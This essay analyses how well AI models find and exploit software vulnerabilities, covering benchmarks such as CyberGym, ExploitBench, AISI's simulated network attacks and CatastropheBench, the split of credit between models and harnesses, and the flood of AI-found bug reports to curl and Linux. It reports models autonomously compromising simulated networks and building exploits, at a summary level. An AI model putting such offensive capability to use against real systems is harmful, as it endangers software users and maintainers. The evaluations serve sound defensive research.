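
Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher quoted in Willison (2026), thinks security work may be the "most LLM-amenable software engineering problem." Flaws follow patterns, a huge number of examples are public, and a model can test its guesses and try again. Reinforcement learning also works best under these conditions.

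### Claude Mythos Preview

Two months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners. Carlini and colleagues used the same simple harness as before, so most of the difference from Opus 4.6 should come from the model. They also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points into roughly 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash that each could cause. A forum post titled *Claude Mythos Preview* lists the two models' scores on CyberGym, a benchmark that asks a model to reproduce known vulnerabilities:

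| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Less severe crashes in the open-source projects | 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Complete takeovers of a program in those projects | 0 | 10 |
| Working attacks built from known Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
| CyberGym score | 66.6% | 83.1% |

The number of less severe crashes slightly more than doubled, and the failure rate on CyberGym halved. These gains are large for two months but modest next to the improvement in building attacks, which Opus 4.6 could hardly do at all. A code analysis tool mainly has to find flaws, so the new model was a smaller step for such tools than the headlines about attacks suggested.

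The CyberGym scores call for some caution because Anthropic had described even the older Opus 4.5 as close to solving the whole benchmark, which doesn't fit its successor's score of 66.6%. Repeated attempts may have been counted differently.

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not train the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, and that the gains came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, vulnerability finding will tend to improve and level off along with language models' general abilities.

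Even a much better model finds flaws by searching widely. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of less than $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

The number of security bugs Mozilla fixed rose to between 60 and 70 a month in February and March 2026, and to 423 in April. An early version of Mythos Preview had found 271 of the April bugs, of which Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Outsiders reported 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third by older methods such as fuzzing.

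The 271 flaws are about 12 times the 22 found with Opus 4.6, but the two searches differed in more than the model. The 22 came from a two-week search by Anthropic's researchers, whereas by April Mozilla had its own harness running on many machines at once. Mozilla credits both the models and the harness. However, the Opus 4.6 search came first and presumably removed some of the easier flaws, which makes the later result more impressive.

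The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an "elite human researcher" could have found any of the bugs. But a small team could now find more such bugs in a few weeks.

### Whether Anthropic overstated Mythos

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release widely, and some security experts thought this was marketing. Their best evidence was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI made generally available within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level security tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. The security writer Bruce Schneier summed up the result in a post titled *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence describes a further argument, that GPT-5.5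 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its release. Skeptics also noted that much smaller models could recognize some of the same flaws when pointed to the right code, and that Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in the widely used program curl.

Defenders of Anthropic's account reply that most of those benchmarks test general hacking skills or known flaws, whereas the company claimed its model could find new flaws and build attacks from them. Tests closer to that claim do show a gap between Mythos Preview and other models. ExploitBench gives models 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview achieved the most serious kind of attack on 16 to 18 of them, and GPT-5.5 on one or two. XBOW, a company that sells AI security testing, found Mythos Preview substantially better than earlier models at spotting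 possible flaws, especially when it could read the source code. XBOW added that GPT-5.5 was much cheaper and probably the better choice for most purposes.

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence either way, because it also depends on safeguards, how quickly defenders fix flaws and what attackers choose to do. The rebuttal is fairly convincing on building attacks, but the evidence for a wide lead over GPT-5.5 in finding flaws is weaker, because ExploitBench starts from known flaws.

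The dispute over Mythos hardly affects the question of a plateau. The skeptics' best argument against Anthropic is that GPT-5.5 was just as good. If so, two companies reached that level within weeks of each other, which is evidence that progress was broad. GPT-5.5's predecessor, GPT-5.4, had scored only 52.4% on AISI's expert tasks, and AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

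### AISI's simulated networks

AISI also tests successive models on the same simulated attacks. In one, "The Last Ones", a model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers to reach a protected database. It looks for weaknesses, steals passwords and moves from one computer to the next. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

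No model had completed the attack before Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* gives the average number of steps for the early models. AISI has since built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger defenses and no weakness that its designers put there on purpose:

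| Model | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average | |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 attempts, 22 steps on average | |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 attempts | |
| Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 attempts | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | nearly complete | never |
| GPT-6 Astra | | all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | | all 12 runs |

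Ten attempts are too few to rank models that are close together. If two models each had a 45% chance of success per attempt, their totals would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time, so Mythos Preview's improvement from three successes to six could be luck. However, AISI reports that the later version also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, and this is evidence that the improvement was real. AISI concludes that a model can improve noticeably between releases.

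The results on Zero Energy differ too much to be due to chance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the models had to find routes nobody had planned. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

The conditions favored the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

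Attacking a network also differs from reviewing code, because an attacker needs only one way in, while a reviewer wants to find every flaw. If a network has ten weaknesses and a model breaks in through the same one every time, it has a perfect score as an attacker and a recall of 10% as a reviewer. A false alarm barely slows an attacker, who can try something else, but in code review someone has to read each one. AISI's results are good evidence that models have become better at long, many-step security work, which code analysis also requires, but they don't measure a scanner's precision or recall.

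### The models of autumn 2026

Other tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, found a large but less absolute improvement. The security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real, current software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the number of solved challenges rose from 34 to 86:

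| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The same pair of models went from never succeeding on Zero Energy to always succeeding. The gain of about two and a half times on FrontierCyber is probably a better guide to the size of the improvement. A single long attack succeeds only if every stage does, so a moderate improvement at each stage can turn constant failure into constant success, as in the five-step example.

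Irregular's difficulty labels are not very reliable, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. In a separate set of narrower tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success at finding and exploiting flaws, up from its predecessor's 85%, but it was no better at avoiding detection.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where GPT-5.5 had managed one or two of the most serious attacks in the spring. It also found two previously unknown flaws in testing, and OpenAI limited the released model to code review and patching, according to The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026). noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the model scored only 39.0% on a version of the benchmark that OpenAI had rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have seen some of the older flaws in training,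 or the recent ones may be harder. Either way, the 39% is a better indication of how the model would do on new code.

Models still struggle to find flaws in web applications when they can't read the source code. BB Arena runs models against 100 private test applications and counts a success only if the model proves all four stages of an attack. In late November, BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* listed Claude Opus 5 first, with 22 successes, while GPT-5.6 Sol had 12. A code analysis tool can read the source code, so it should do better, but even strong models are still far from finding these flaws reliably.

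### CatastropheBench

ZeroPath, which had reported the stall in 2025, published a benchmark in July 2026 that every model failed. The benchmark, described in *Introducing CatastropheBench* (2026), requires a model to find an unknown flaw in some of the internet's most important software and use it to run a program of the attacker's choice on the computer hosting that software. The seven main targets are all recent versions and include Firefox, two database systems and several web servers. ZeroPath also added 2010 and 2015 versions of six projects, which it expected to be easier.

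A model gets the source code but no internet access. ZeroPath then tries the finished attack on a fresh copy of the target and on a second copy built differently. An attack counts only if it runs a program that can prove it ran. ZeroPath also included two deliberately weak targets to make sure the scoring could register a success.

GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 each made 19 runs and scored zero on all of them. GPT-5.6 submitted seven attacks and Opus 5 submitted three, but none worked. Opus 5 refused ten of its runs, so at most nine of its zero scores can be used to judge its ability.

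Each model had 19 runs, which matches the seven current and twelve old targets, so it apparently got only one try at each. A model with a 1% chance of success per run would score zero in 19 runs about 83% of the time, but 1,000 runs would produce ten working attacks on average. Anthropic's researchers needed about 1,000 runs to get several dozen findings from OpenBSD, and most of those were presumably much less serious than what CatastropheBench requires.

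A benchmark on which every model scores zero, like a saturated one, can't show whether models are improving. The published results also predate GPT-6 Astra. Irregular reports that this model found a flaw in the latest version of a widely used open-source database system and built an attack that ran commands with the database server's privileges. Irregular has not named the system. If it is one of the two database systems in CatastropheBench, and the attack works under ZeroPath's conditions, the score may no longer be zero.

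Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra's success did not extend to the best-protected targets. OpenAI reserves its highest risk rating, "Critical", for models that can attack many such systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them. Before the release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level.

### What kind of stall it was

ZeroPath's stall was temporary. Less than a year after Valentine's report, a general-purpose model with no special harness was finding hundreds of serious flaws in well-tested software, and at least two newer generations have done better.

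Gains in vulnerability finding seem mostly to have lagged behind gains in the models. Reasoning models were improving on AISI's tasks in late 2024 and 2025, but the early ones could not yet complete long tasks reliably, and tools written for older models made little use of them. Mozilla's experience fits this well. It gave up on the models of 2024 because of their false alarms, then succeeded with Opus 4.6 once it had a harness in which the model could test whether suspected bugs were real. If the older models were as bad at running such tests as they were at judging code by reading it, neither the newer model nor the harness would have been enough alone.

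Some of the stall was probably particular to ZeroPath. Its own test was nearly saturated, and the other developer working on the same problem got more from the same versions of Sonnet. But that developer and Mozilla both had some of the same trouble, so a badly designed tool doesn't fully explain the stall.

Valentine's complaint may still hold for part of vulnerability finding. ZeroPath looked for flaws in internet services, where a tool often has to work out what the owners meant to allow. Most of the dramatic results since then involve memory errors, which a crash can confirm. XBOW's tests indicate that models have improved on web applications too, but web applications have no record comparable to Firefox's, and the best score on BB Arena is still 22 out of 100.

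## How much comes from the model and how much from the software around it

In early 2025, ZeroPath's scanner kept improving because its engineers improved the harness, the software around the model, while new models added almost nothing. If much of the performance of code analysis tools generally comes from the harness, they could keep getting better through a plateau in language models, but they would stall too if most of it comes from the model.

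Neither has a fixed share of the credit, because their contributions multiply:

share of flaws reported = share the harness shows the model × share the model recognizes × share that survives later checks

If the harness shows the model 50% of the flaws, the model recognizes 80% of those, and the tool reports 90% of the flaws recognized, the tool reports 36% of all flaws. A model that recognized every flaw it was shown would raise that to 45%, while a harness that showed the model every flaw would raise it to 72%. If the harness instead showed the model 80% of the flaws and the model recognized 50% of those, the better model would raise the total to 72%.

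### Small models and a flaw credited to Mythos

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, published soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, argued that the system around the model matters more than the model. Its author, Fort, founded AISLE, which sells such a system. The main evidence was a test on one of Anthropic's showcase findings, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The flaw is in a function that copies data from the network into a space that may be too small for it. Fort gave the function to eight small or cheap models, one of which cost $0.11 per million tokens, and all eight found the flaw.

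The models did far worse on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which can only be understood through several steps of reasoning about numbers that wrap around when they get too large. One model produced a full explanation and another a partial one. A third, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

Fort also tested more than 25 models on a short piece of harmless code that looks as if it puts a user's text into a database command. Several small models correctly labeled it harmless, while many larger ones wrongly flagged it as vulnerable. But some small models also failed, some large ones passed, and one example isn't enough to rank the models.

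After a reader noticed that one small model still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the corrected code, Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. All 18 runs on the faulty version reported a flaw, but so did 12 of the 18 on the corrected one. Only one model was right every time. A model that calls both versions vulnerable hasn't told them apart, so the result of eight out of eight is much weaker than it looks.

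### Recognizing a flaw and finding it

Someone who shows a model a single function has already done the search. Asking about that function also hints that it contains a flaw, and Fort's prompt for the OpenBSD flaw told the models to consider wraparound. In a whole project, a model has to pick out that function from thousands of others and report nothing about nearly all the rest. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on how well these models would do in an unaided scan.

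Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured part of the software's contribution by comparing how models did with a whole file and with only the relevant function. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, looked for the same two flaws, one in FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD, eight times each. Given the whole file, they named the right function as their main finding in only 3 of 80 runs. Given only the function, the three leading commercial models identified the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 runs. On the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave at least two of the three parts of the explanation in 14 of 16 runs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the flaw every time.

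The essay *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* cites this experiment as evidence that AISLE's results don't hold up under realistic conditions, and says the models mostly failed even when they were given the function. The second claim doesn't match Semgrep's figures. The experiment supports the critics' point that Fort's test left out the hard part, but it also shows how much a model gains when something narrows the search.

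A harness can do that narrowing. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes one in which the model divides a file into chunks and a separate agent examines each chunk. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs with this harness, after missing it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 missed it in all three runs with the same harness. The first comparison suggests that the harness matters and the second that the model does, but both are small, and the first also involves different prompts. Vidoc also sells a code-scanning product, and its researchers, not the harness, chose the file.

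### Scanning whole projects with cheap models

Fort's second test, described in *System Over Model*, removed that choice by using a simple scanner that goes through every file in a project. For each file, a cheap model writes a short security briefing, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings several times. Fort ran the scanner on the roughly 35,000 files of FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system. Hundreds of findings survived the reviews. Fort examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and reported several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed.

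The reviews helped reduce false alarms. The small model GPT-OSS-20b flagged the corrected FreeBSD function in all three direct tests but in none of three scanner runs. However, it found the real flaw in only two of three scanner runs, compared with all three direct tests. Fort also admits that the scanner would probably miss most of the flaws that AISLE's full system found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The scanner's prompt lists common programming mistakes, and critics point out that the FreeBSD flaw matches one of them. Fort doesn't report finding the OpenBSD flaw with the scanner.

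In *System Over Model, Tested*, the outside researcher clearbluejar repeated the test on about 50 FreeBSD files with two models that can run on a home computer. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first. In repeated tests on the relevant file or finding, one model caught it 17 times out of 17 and the other kept it in 11 of 14 reviews. False alarms were the larger problem, since only one of the first model's 30 final reports described a real defect. The researcher, who teaches a course on such methods, then had the same model check whether an attacker could reach each flaw, which cut the 30 reports to five. The known flaw was not among the 30, but when the researcher submitted it separately, the new stage kept it five times out of five.

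The security researcher Niels Provos, who added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998, used a more elaborate harness. In an article carried by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry for internet addresses, Provos describes a workflow in which one agent decides what to investigate next and sends specialized agents to do it. They record their results in a shared journal, so each can start fresh without losing earlier work. The first version, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the OpenBSD flaw but didn't prove it. The proof required Opus 4.6 and some manual guidance.

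Provos's new finds are better evidence, because there were no published reports of them for a model to draw on. The improved workflow found unreported flaws or significant bugs in four widely used projects. One was an 18-year-old flaw, which it found after Provos changed only the model, switching to GLM 5.1, whose weights anyone can download. However, a smaller model couldn't run the workflow, and Provos concludes that model quality "sets the floor" for what a harness can achieve. Provos didn't run the models without the workflow, so the results don't show how much the workflow added.

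Covering more of the code can be enough to improve a model's results, as in the file-by-file test that PentesterLab describes. The tester, Eddie Zhang, ran a model on local hardware, and it found the unpublished flaw more reliably than leading models did because its harness covered every file. The same harness then found an unknown flaw in another program within eight hours. This approach suits flaws visible within one file but will work less well when the evidence is spread over many.

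### Changing one and keeping the other

The best attempt to separate the two effects comes from Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* They used a real program whose flaws were not public and an open-source harness called DeepSec, in which ordinary software picks out suspicious files, a model investigates them, and the same model then rechecks its findings. For four models, they compared a minimal prompt with a detailed one, which lists types of flaws and common false alarms. They also tried the detailed prompt with a map of how the program's functions connect. These are the numbers of confirmed security flaws, averaged over two runs:

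| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

GPT-5.5 found 2.6 times as many flaws as GLM-5.1 with the minimal prompt, but only 1.2 times as many with the detailed one. The detailed prompt therefore brought the weaker model close to the stronger one but did little for the stronger one. Part of GLM-5.1's gain may come from doing more work, because its runs cost five times as much with the detailed prompt. The share of its reports that were false also rose, from 13% to 28%.

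Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasize that the prompt and map together raised a severity-weighted score by 86% for Gemma and only 2% for GPT-5.5. But the map improved on the detailed prompt only for Gemma, and GLM-5.1 did much worse with it. Results also varied a lot between runs, sometimes by a third. Every version kept the steps that choose files and recheck findings, so GPT-5.5's small gain doesn't show that a strong model needs no harness.

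The model also mattered a great deal. Across 24 configurations with the detailed prompt, the average number of confirmed flaws per run ranged from 11.5 to 121. GLM-5.3 had the highest total, finding 69% more than the earlier GLM-5.1. But the general agent software that ran the models inside DeepSec also differed, so the harness wasn't completely fixed.

Other studies also find that results depend heavily on the model. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) presents a benchmark from the scanner company Snyk. When two models examined the same suspicious code in the DeepSec harness, one found 37 of 56 flaws and the other found one. In a different harness, Claude Opus 5 found 14 flaws that the smaller Sonnet 5 missed, and missed two that Sonnet 5 found. Replacing that harness's built-in security prompt raised the total from 83 to 93 of 105 flaws and cut the cost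 by more than a third. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) used the same system with every model. Leading models proved 37 to 41 flaws, and lightweight ones proved 26 or 27.

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) makes the strongest claim for the harness. The test used 144 real flaws of one type, which let a user reach another user's records. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses. With a standard prompt and no special harness, recall varied 5.7-fold across models, from 6.7% for the weakest to 38.2% for Opus 5. Semgrep concludes that the harness matters more, but the two ranges are close, and both depend on which models and harnesses are included. Semgrep discloses that one of the harnesses was its own product.

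A harness can also make a model perform worse. GPT-5.6 Sol found 24.7% of these flaws with the standard prompt, but in one of the three harnesses it did worse than Claude Mythos, which found 13.9%. Mythos was available only in Anthropic's security harness, which looks for many types of flaws, so that harness may explain much of its low score.

In ordinary programming, the choice of harness may matter much less. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested models on 58 series of coding tasks and found that none of three alternative harnesses raised any model's success rate. This may be because those harnesses gave the models much the same access to the code, whereas security harnesses differ in what they show a model and how they check its answers.

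### What cheaper runs buy

Zhang's file-by-file scan processed 120 million tokens. At the prices Fort listed in April, that much input would cost about $600 with Opus 4.6 and less than $4 with GPT-OSS-20b, not counting the models' output. A team that could afford one scan with Opus 4.6 could instead use GPT-OSS-20b to repeat the scan many times or to scan its other programs too.

The cheapest approach doesn't necessarily find the most. Fort's scans of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels cost less than $100, including all related tests, and produced a handful of confirmed bugs. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) puts the cost of an OpenAI search of the Linux kernel at about $1.2 million. The search found 948 flaws that could give an attacker more privileges, at roughly $1,270 each. But paying more doesn't always help. Tal and colleagues found that one Claude configuration cost 5.7 times as much as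 another but agreed less well with their reference findings.

Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, measured what repeated cheap runs add. The researchers, all affiliated with AISLE, took 95 published flaws that the company's AI tools had found. They told ten inexpensive models which files to examine and ran each model four times in the same harness. A single run found 68% of what the same model found in four, and the three extra runs added 12 to 20 flaws. Mixing models helped further:

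| Runs | Flaws found (of 95) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four with GPT-5.6 Luna, the best single model | 65 | $128 |
| One with each of the four best models | 68 on average | |
| Twelve, split among three cheap models | 70 | $66 |
| Forty, four with each of the ten models | 84 | |

Extra steps in the harness helped less than extra runs. A briefing on each file's purpose and entry points raised the average share of flaws found from 52% to 54% and the number of findings per rediscovered flaw from 3.4 to 4.1.

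The last row of the table also shows the limit of repetition. Ten times as many runs as in the first row found only 19 more flaws, and none of the forty runs found the remaining 11. Nine of those were in C programs, where the evidence often depends on what many other parts of the program have done. Repeated runs of one model also agreed more often than independent runs would, so each further run adds less than the simple formula for repeated scans predicts. The true limit is probably lower than 84 of 95, because the test includes only flaws that an AI tool had already found, and the models were told where to look.

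Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their Pillow scans. Ten runs with GPT-5 mini, at about $161 each, covered 97% to 99% of the findings that stronger models reported, but together they cost more than a single $900 run with GPT-5.5. The newer GPT-5.6 Luna reported nearly as many findings per run as GPT-5 mini for $71, so ten runs would cost $710. But lower prices would not have helped with most of the flaws later disclosed in Pillow, because the harness never showed them to the model.

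## False reports and the people who check them

Now that a scan can cost a few dollars, people can afford to scan software they have nothing to do with and send the results to its maintainers. The maintainers then have to work out which reports are right, which can take them days.

The most detailed public record of this work comes from curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Curl has about 176,000 lines of code and an estimated thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the security reports it receives.

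### Worthless reports and useful lists

curl began paying rewards for security reports in 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* and earlier posts, Stenberg describes how that went. The first 477 reports, up to October 2024, contained 73 real vulnerabilities (15.4%) and 92 ordinary bugs (19%). Another 65% were neither.

By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. Obvious AI fabrications, which maintainers call "slop", made up about 20% of the reports. Excluding them raises the share of real vulnerabilities only to about 6%, so they can't account for the whole decline. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of the other reporters too.

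Each report took three or four members of curl's seven-person security team between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. If 15% of reports are real, the team spends 10 to 80 hours on reports for every real vulnerability. If 5% are real, it spends 30 to 240 hours. Some members might have only three hours a week for curl. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

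Useful AI findings had begun to arrive in the meantime. According to *A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025), the first came from a team at Google in August 2025. In September, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of which he had found with ZeroPath's scanner. The list surprised the curl team, which already ran several conventional analyzers and fixed everything they reported. ZeroPath's scanner could read code without building the program, which helped because curl has too many possible combinations of optional parts for anyone to build and test them all. The scanner also flagged places where code broke the rules of an internet protocol or contradicted its own comments.

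The team made about 50 fixes from that first list and found few complete false alarms in it. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of October 17, 2025, that the team had gone through 809 issues from ZeroPath and AISLE, and that about 15% had led to fixes. If the first list had about 200 issues and led to 50 fixes, the other 600 or so led to about 70, so the rate fell from 25% to about 12% within weeks. Stenberg thought the easy fixes were mostly done and saw "a diminishing return". Most of these fixes were for ordinary bugs, so the 15% isn't comparable with the share of reports that were vulnerabilities.

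Good and bad reports kept arriving together for months. In one week of December 2025, curl received twelve reports through HackerOne, a website for submitting them, and confirmed none. In an email on December 20, Stenberg mentioned a stream of good reports that same week, some sent by email.

### What changed in spring 2026

The worthless reports nearly stopped in March 2026. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share of reports that were confirmed had returned to 15–16%, even though reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025 and almost all involved AI.

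When asked why, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". But curl had stopped paying rewards a few weeks earlier, which may have driven away people hoping for easy money. Better tools were still probably the main cause, because other projects noticed the same change at about the same time. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, told the press that "the world switched" about a month before he spoke (The Register's *Linux kernel czar says AI bug reports aren't slop anymore* (2026)).

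These are the confirmed shares that Stenberg has published, for all incoming reports and for two individual scans:

| Period or scan | Number | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | 477 reports | 15.4% |
| January to early July 2025 | about two reports a week | about 5% |
| March and April 2026 | about twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| Claude Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 claims | 1 |
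| Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 claims | 5 (11%) |

The share of reports describing real vulnerabilities only returned to 15%, but the share describing ordinary bugs rose from 19% before 2025 to 43% for much of 2026. In total, nearly 60% of reports now described something worth fixing, up from about 35%. AI tools had become better than earlier reporters at finding real defects, but they still often mistook ordinary bugs for vulnerabilities.

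*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of curl that someone with access to the Mythos model ran and sent to the curl team. The scan reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the team accepted one, at low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were limitations that curl's documentation already explains. The results also included about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms among them.

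In November, curl joined OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service for important open-source projects, and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five (11%) were real vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so the share of real ones would have been somewhat higher in the spring.

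By then, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with nine published in all of 2025, according to Stenberg's review of that year. The new problem was therefore the number of good reports. In May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that handling them took up almost every working day. The team refused all vulnerability reports in July to recover. Since late October, it has handled low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, hoping that outsiders will share the work.

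### The Linux kernel

Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, described the reports sent to the kernel's private security list in a comment quoted by Willison (2026). Two years earlier, the list had received two or three a week. That rose to about ten a week, with AI slop accounting for the increase, and then to between five and ten a day in early 2026. Most of the 2026 reports were correct, though Tarreau gives no percentage. The team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

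In 2025, Kroah-Hartman counted only about one made-up AI report a week (LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025)). The kernel therefore suffered much less from worthless reports than curl did, but both projects began receiving large numbers of good reports at about the same time.

It also led different people to report the same bug, often on the same day, which was new. In May, the kernel's founder, Linus Torvalds, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable", and Slashdot quotes him describing "enormous duplication". Developers were spending their time forwarding reports or explaining that someone had already fixed the bug.

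If several researchers find the same bug with similar tools, an attacker can probably find it too, so keeping it secret achieves little. Tom's Hardware reports that the kernel's documentation now tells people to send AI-found bugs directly to the relevant maintainers as public reports. The reports must be short and include a tested way to reproduce the problem. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) covers a further revision of the rules, which confirms that AI-found bugs get no period of secrecy.

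The number of fixes has also grown. Kroah-Hartman counts the CVEs (numbered entries in a public list of known vulnerabilities) that each kernel release fixes. A Russian news report, *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), gives an average of about 500 for versions 6.9 to 6.19, more than 1,000 from version 7.0 and more than 1,500 for version 7.2. These are fixes to existing flaws, so the higher counts don't mean new versions are less safe. According to TechSpot, the vast majority are low priority or affect obsolete hardware drivers and features. Maintainers removed dozens at once by deleting old drivers.

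### What a low yield means

A scan may find few flaws because the tool is weak or because few flaws are left. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which 60 are easy to find and 40 are hard. An older tool finds the 60 easy ones, and the maintainers fix them. A newer tool can find all the easy flaws and half of the hard ones, but it is run after the fixes, so it finds only 20. The newer tool looks worse if we compare only these counts, even though it would have found 80 of the original 100 flaws.

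ZeroPath made much the same comparison in *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test* (Walker, 2026), between the one vulnerability Mythos found in curl and nearly 170 earlier fixes for bugs that Rogers had found with ZeroPath and other scanners. But Mythos searched curl after those fixes had been made. The 170 also included bugs that weren't vulnerabilities, so the comparable figure for Mythos is about 20.

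Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier tools, but acknowledged that those tools had already found the easier bugs. That explanation is reasonable for ordinary bugs but less convincing for vulnerabilities, because curl still had many. The release after the scan fixed 18, a record at the time according to AISLE. The next fixed nine, and the October release fixed 22. The three releases fixed 49 in total, including the one Mythos found. Most were probably in the code at the time of the scan, though some may have been added later.

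The scan therefore seems to have missed most of the vulnerabilities that people found over the next five months. It was a single scan, and it gave so few false alarms that it may have left out doubtful findings. The later searches involved many more people and tools. AISLE, which has an interest in the story, thinks Stenberg's post about Mythos set off a wave of research on curl. None of this is evidence that models had stopped improving, and the same model had just found 271 flaws in Firefox.

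Running the old and new tools on the same version of the code is a fair way to tell whether a low count comes from a weak tool or a well-checked program. In the example above, the older tool would find none of the remaining 40 flaws and the newer one would find 20. On the original version, the older tool would find 60 and the newer one 80. If the two tools scored the same on both versions, that would be good reason to suspect a plateau. It also helps to run the newer tool on a similar program that nobody has scanned with AI. If it found many flaws there, that would mean the first program was the reason for the low count.

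Testers can also plant flaws, as the US research agency DARPA did in curl and other programs for a 2025 competition. If a tool finds 15 of 20 planted flaws, its recall on flaws of that kind is about 75%, however many natural ones remain. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so planting them works better for comparing tools than for estimating how many natural flaws each tool would miss.

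Even a perfect tool's monthly findings will eventually plateau. If developers add three flaws a month, no tool can average more than three findings a month once the old flaws are gone. curl's developers recently merged about 200 bug fixes in just over three weeks, and Stenberg notes that fixes and new features keep adding flaws.

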